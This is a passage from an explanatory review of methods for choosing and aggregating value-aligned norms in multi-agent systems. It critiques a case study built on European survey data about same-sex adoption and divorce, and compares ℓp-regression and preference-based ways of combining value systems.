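Montes and Sierra need less from the designer because their method tunes the numbers inside a norm, such as a tax rate, but it optimises for only one value at a time. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, tune for several values at once in the same simulated society. Its government taxes five wealth groups, catches and fines tax evaders, and redistributes the money. Equality is high when wealth is evenly spread, and fairness, somewhat oddly, is high when most evaders are in the poorest group.

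| Solution | Fairness | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Montes and Sierra, tuned for equality | 0 | 0.95 |
| Montes and Sierra, tuned for fairness | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Riad and colleagues, tuned for both | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Riad and colleagues compute a range of compromises in which no value can improve without another getting worse, and let the simulated citizens vote on them. Because no weights are fixed in advance, this avoids the arbitrary step of turning a ranking into relevance. But each citizen picks at random which norm to care about, so the vote is poor evidence of anyone's values.

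The comparison in the table is also doubtful. By the paper's own description, the government can catch at most half of the evaders, and the shares of the redistributed money must add up to 100%. The solution tuned for both values catches 92%, and its printed shares add up to about 276%. Both of Montes and Sierra's solutions respect the limits. (This is a check of the printed numbers, not a published correction.)

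Other methods generate the rules themselves. An overview of the field in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) includes a proof that finding even one conditional norm that correctly sorts recorded behaviour is NP-complete, so this problem, too, has no known fast general solution. Language models can now propose rules in plain words, but those rules may depend on evidence that nobody collects. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search*, by Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026), addresses this by building each rule from five parts: whom it covers, what triggers it, what it demands, what evidence shows a violation and how someone checks. A program fills in the parts from templates, the institution's records and a language model's suggestions. It then tries changes, favouring combinations that the records can support, before writing the rule as a sentence.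 The average quality score, assigned by another language model, rose from 68.8% to 81.0%.

A rule for staff attendance at a restaurant, for example, should rely on the check-in log rather than on unrecorded testimony. Kong and colleagues' program starts from a goal the user supplies, so it does not determine which of several competing values should prevail, but it could produce candidate norms for a method that does. It would also fill a gap in the 2023 model, which scores an unenforceable norm as highly as one that everybody obeys.

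Full control over norms is harder to assume when agents are built on language models. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), designers of older multi-agent systems could write a rule such as "agent A must pay the fee if it enters the park" in a logic that the agents processed directly. Agents built on language models mostly get their norms as general instructions in ordinary language or learn them in training, so a designer cannot simply set the variable for such a norm to 0.

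Some norms emerge without a designer. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Ashery and colleagues in which large groups of language-model agents spontaneously developed shared naming conventions, and a minority could change which convention prevailed. Serramià and colleagues concede that their method can only measure how well norms that emerge this way fit the values. Someone must also identify the norms before they can be measured. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that watching what the agents do may not be enough for this, because a norm also depends on what the agents expect of one another.

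## What did the method recommend for three European countries, and whose values did it use?

Serramià and colleagues made up the scores in the litter example, but their one case study with real data uses the European Values Study, a survey of moral and social attitudes repeated every nine years since 1981. They took the 2017 answers from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic. A policy-maker in each country has to regulate adoption by same-sex couples and divorce when it is justified. The candidate norms are a permission and a prohibition for each action, and each permission is incompatible with the matching prohibition. The team left out obligations to adopt or to divorce because these did not seem reasonable.

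The value system contains only religion and permissiveness. The authors considered secularism as the counterpart to religion, but chose permissiveness because it concerns sexual freedom and so suits the survey's questions on homosexual couples and divorce.

### From survey answers to scores

The weights come from a question about how important religion is in the respondent's life. The authors assume that people who call it important rank religion above permissiveness and that everyone else does the reverse. The relevance of each value is the share of respondents assumed to rank it first. In Sweden, 371 people called religion important and 818 did not, so religion gets a relevance of 0.31 and permissiveness 0.69.

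Two more questions supply the judgements. Question Q27A asks how far people agree that "homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples", from 1 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement. Question Q44G asks whether divorce can be justified, from 1 for never to 10 for always. The authors convert both scales to the range from −1 to 1:

- adoption: α⁺ = (3 − answer) / 2
- divorce: α⁺ = (answer − 5.5) / 4.5

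The authors use the religious group's answers as the judgement of the action under the value of religion, and everyone else's answers as the judgement under permissiveness. They do not state how they combine a group's answers into one number, but presumably they take the mean. The survey has no question about refraining from adoption or divorce, so they set α⁻ to −α⁺.

| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
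|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of religion | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Adoption, α⁺ for religion | 0.44 | −0.64 | −0.09 |
| Adoption, α⁺ for permissiveness | 0.61 | −0.58 | 0.12 |
| Divorce, α⁺ for religion | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0.01 |
| Divorce, α⁺ for permissiveness | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| **Score for permitting adoption** | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.07 |
| **Score for permitting divorce** | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0.25 |

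A prohibition has the same score as the matching permission with the sign reversed, so the solver only chooses the one with the positive score from each pair. The method therefore permits both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibits both in Albania. The article does not compare these recommendations with the law in any of the three countries.

### A long way round to the average answer

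With ε set to 1 and α⁻ equal to −α⁺, a permission's promotion score is simply α⁺. The score for permitting adoption in Sweden is then

0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56

Here 0.31 is the religious group's share of the sample and 0.44 is that group's mean answer, while 0.69 and 0.61 are the same figures for everyone else. Multiplying each group's mean by its share and adding the results gives the mean of the whole sample. Apart from missing responses, the value alignment score is therefore the average answer to the survey question, and splitting people by religion has no effect on it. Converted back to the original scale, the average answer on same-sex parents is 1.9 in Sweden, 2.9 in the Czech Republic and 4.2 in Albania. The method permits adoption wherever the average is below 3, the midpoint. (This equivalence is a check on the article's formulas and has not appeared as a published objection.)

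The remaining settings don't change any decisions either. Setting α⁻ to 0, an alternative Serramià and colleagues mention, halves every score. Lowering ε shrinks the scores of the permissions but never changes their sign.

If we swap the two weights in each country, so that Swedes and Czechs put religion first and Albanians put permissiveness first, only one of the six decisions changes. The score for permitting adoption in the Czech Republic falls from 0.07 to −0.04, so the method prohibits it. No weights could reverse the results in Sweden, where both groups approve of both actions, or in Albania, where both groups disapprove of both.

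A larger set of countries gives much the same picture. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, had already printed the same figures for these three countries, along with 31 others. Swapping the weights in all 34 countries changes 5 of 68 decisions: Czech adoption, and divorce in Poland, Serbia, North Macedonia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. (Both swaps are calculations from the printed figures.)

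Serramià and colleagues conclude that the choice of norms is sensitive to the value system. That is correct if the value system includes the judgements of actions, as it does in their definition. But the difference between Sweden and Albania comes entirely from these judgements. The ranking of values, which the rest of the article carefully turns into weights, determines the result only in the Czech case.

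### What the survey questions measure

Question Q27A is about parenting, not adoption law. Someone who thinks same-sex couples make slightly worse parents may still prefer adoption to a children's home, and someone who thinks they make equally good parents may oppose adoption for other reasons. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the same data, mostly calls the action "parenthood" instead of "adoption". That name fits the question better, but a policy-maker regulating adoption would still need to ask people about adoption.

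The divorce question fits its norm even less well. The norm covers only justified divorces, whereas the survey asks whether divorce can be justified at all. A respondent who answers 3 out of 10 presumably thinks that some divorces are justified, which sounds like a reason to allow those. But the formula converts the answer to −0.56 and counts it in favour of prohibiting them. Even an answer of "never" doesn't support the prohibition, because for that respondent no divorce is justified and the norm would prohibit nothing. The Albanian average is about 4.2. Applied to all 34 countries, the same arithmetic would lead to a recommendation to prohibit justified divorce in ten, including Poland and Romania.

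There is also a gap between a value and the people who hold it. The authors find it interesting that religion in Sweden judges the two actions more favourably than permissiveness does in Albania. If permissiveness is a standard of sexual freedom, it is odd for it to condemn divorce anywhere. What the Albanian figure measures is the opinion of people who don't find religion important, and they may have all sorts of reasons for it. Likewise, a religious Swede may support adoption by same-sex couples for reasons that have nothing to do with religion. (These objections to the proxies come from comparing the questions with the norms, and are not published criticism.)

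Serramià and colleagues present the case study as a proof of concept. They write that a full discussion of their assumptions is out of scope, and that the general method would still apply if some of them needed changing. This is a fair defence of the formulas, which don't depend on any particular survey. But the case study is weak evidence that the formulas are useful, since averaging one column of answers would have given the same recommendations. A better test would ask every respondent to judge adoption separately by several standards, such as religious teaching, personal freedom and the welfare of children, and to rank those standards. The score would then no longer reduce to the average answer to a single question.

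### Majority opinion and minority rights

Few respondents would ever be affected by a rule on adoption by same-sex couples, but everybody's answer counts equally in the score. In Albania, the general population's disapproval is enough for the method to recommend a ban. In the Czech Republic, the method recommends permitting adoption, but if just under 4% of respondents moved from strong agreement to strong disagreement, the average would cross the midpoint and the recommendation would reverse.

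The model has no constraint that protects rights. A designer could leave the ban off the list of candidates, but the permission scores −0.62 in Albania, so the method would then enact neither norm. To guarantee the permission, the designer would have to fix its variable in the integer program at 1. (This fix is derived from the article's formulas.) In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri similarly suggest, as future work, keeping non-negotiable values out of the calculation. Their example is everything that the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits. Someone still has to decide which rights belong on such a list, and a survey of majority opinion is a poor way to do it.

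### Combining many value systems into one

Other researchers work on finding the value system that the 2023 article takes as given. They divide the task into finding out which values matter in a given context, estimating each person's value system, and combining the results. The case study handles the last step by averaging within each country. Lera-Leri and colleagues treat the average as one option among many. For each number in a value system, such as the weight of religion, their method looks for the consensus x that minimises

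(Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − x|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where xᵢ is the number that person or country i holds and wᵢ is the influence of i. The technique is called ℓp-regression, and the designer chooses p. At p = 1 it minimises total disagreement, which gives the median, and the authors call this utilitarian. At p = 2 it gives the mean. As p grows, large disagreements count for more and more, until at p = ∞ only the largest one matters. The authors call this extreme egalitarian, after John Rawls's principle of attending to the worst-off.

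At p = ∞, the weight of religion for Europe as a whole is 0.58, halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22. Neither the other 32 countries nor population affects it. The next table gives the consensus on adoption from the 2024 study, and its last column shows the result of applying the 2023 article's formula to those figures.

| Influence of each country | p | Weight of religion | α⁺ for religion | α⁺ for permissiveness | Score for permitting adoption (own calculation) |
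|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.504 | −0.288 | −0.054 | −0.17 |
| By population | 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.11 |
| By population | 2 | 0.495 | −0.128 | 0.059 | −0.03 |
| Either | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.148 | −0.077 | −0.12 |

A European policy-maker would permit adoption by same-sex couples only in the second row, where populous countries such as Germany and France carry the most weight. Under p = ∞, the setting that the authors associate with maximum fairness, the policy-maker would prohibit it. That setting protects the country whose views are furthest from the rest, which on this question is Azerbaijan, at −0.85 on one of the two judgements. Azerbaijan holds the minority opinion, but same-sex couples are the minority that the rule affects, and they want the opposite. Lera-Leri and colleagues stress that their data, too, serve only to illustrate the method.

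The 2024 study also used data on individuals. In a Dutch municipality, 795 people divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices in writing. An existing method used these answers to estimate how each person ranked five values, including cost-effectiveness and protection of nature. Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ cut the largest gap between a person's ranking and the consensus from 3 places to 2, while the average gap rose by at most 8%. But at p = ∞ all five values tie for third place, so a policy-maker cannot use the consensus to set priorities. At p = 2, cost-effectiveness comes first, protection of nature comes second, and the other three tie.

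### Who chooses the principle?

Advice on choosing p comes from Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*. They recommend p = 1 when the participants are representative and broadly agree, p = ∞ when a minority needs special care, and something in between to correct for low turnout among poorer citizens. Their example for p = ∞ is a vote on replacing stairs with ramps, which few people need but which matters greatly to those who do. The European figures give a reason for caution: the most distant voter could just as well be someone who strongly opposes spending money on ramps. (The caution is an inference from the formula.)

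They also warn that combining opposed judgements can produce one that nobody holds. For instance, some people associate security with gun control, and others with owning a gun. The case study's figures have the same problem, since the midpoint between religion's judgement of adoption in Sweden (0.44) and in Albania (−0.64) is −0.10, which describes neither country. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest splitting such a value in two, say into public and personal security, or letting people talk before their judgements are combined. A citizens' panel could draft a shared value system without an expensive survey, though discussion can lead to groupthink and polarisation. They also propose a method, not yet built, that compares decisions instead of numbers. It would pick the consensus whose decisions differ least from those that each person's own value system would lead to.

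Trevorrow and Ajmeri object that existing methods have a central authority pick the principle. In their method, the participants' own preferences determine it. Each participant states a preference between utilitarian and egalitarian decision-making. The program combines these preferences repeatedly, starting at p = 1 and raising p in steps of 0.1 until the result hardly changes. It averages the results, takes the p whose result is closest to that average, and uses this p to combine the participants' values.

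Serramià and co-authors tested the method on the 2016 European Social Survey, treating each country's average answers as one participant, and arrived at p = 2.5. They then ranked five methods for each country by how close the consensus came to that country's values. Under Borda count, a voting system that awards points by rank, the new method scored 76. The runner-up scored 70 using p = 2.2, the point at which the consensus is equally far from the two extremes.

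The lead is small, and it depended on using preferences about principles that matched the countries' values. With artificial preferences, the simpler method did better in seven of eight trials. The policy, an EU-wide social benefit scheme, also came out almost exactly neutral under all five methods, so the choice of p made little practical difference. The designers still had to choose a rule for combining the participants' views on the principle.

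### Several value systems for one society

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues doubt that a society should have a single value system. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), they define a society's value system as a set of value systems, one for each group of like-minded people. People state which of two options better fits a given value and which they prefer overall. From these comparisons, a program works out a shared meaning for each value, sorts the people into groups, and finds how heavily each group weighs the values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same team argues for learning values this way because estimates based on surveys need so much human moderation that they are hard to scale up.

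The approach has had some success in simulations. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) created 15 artificial firefighters who weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs in five different ways. They measured success by representativeness, the share of comparisons in which a group's value system agrees with its member, averaged over the members. The new method scored 0.968 on average, against 0.922 and 0.915 for two rivals. In most runs it found four groups, although the researchers had built in five.

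These methods assume that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much they weight it. The European data show close to the opposite. Swedes and Albanians, for example, disagree strongly about what religion implies for adoption. Keeping groups separate also leaves the policy-maker with a decision, because a single law has to cover everyone. In the Czech Republic, the religious group's judgements favour prohibiting adoption by same-sex couples, while everyone else's favour permitting it.
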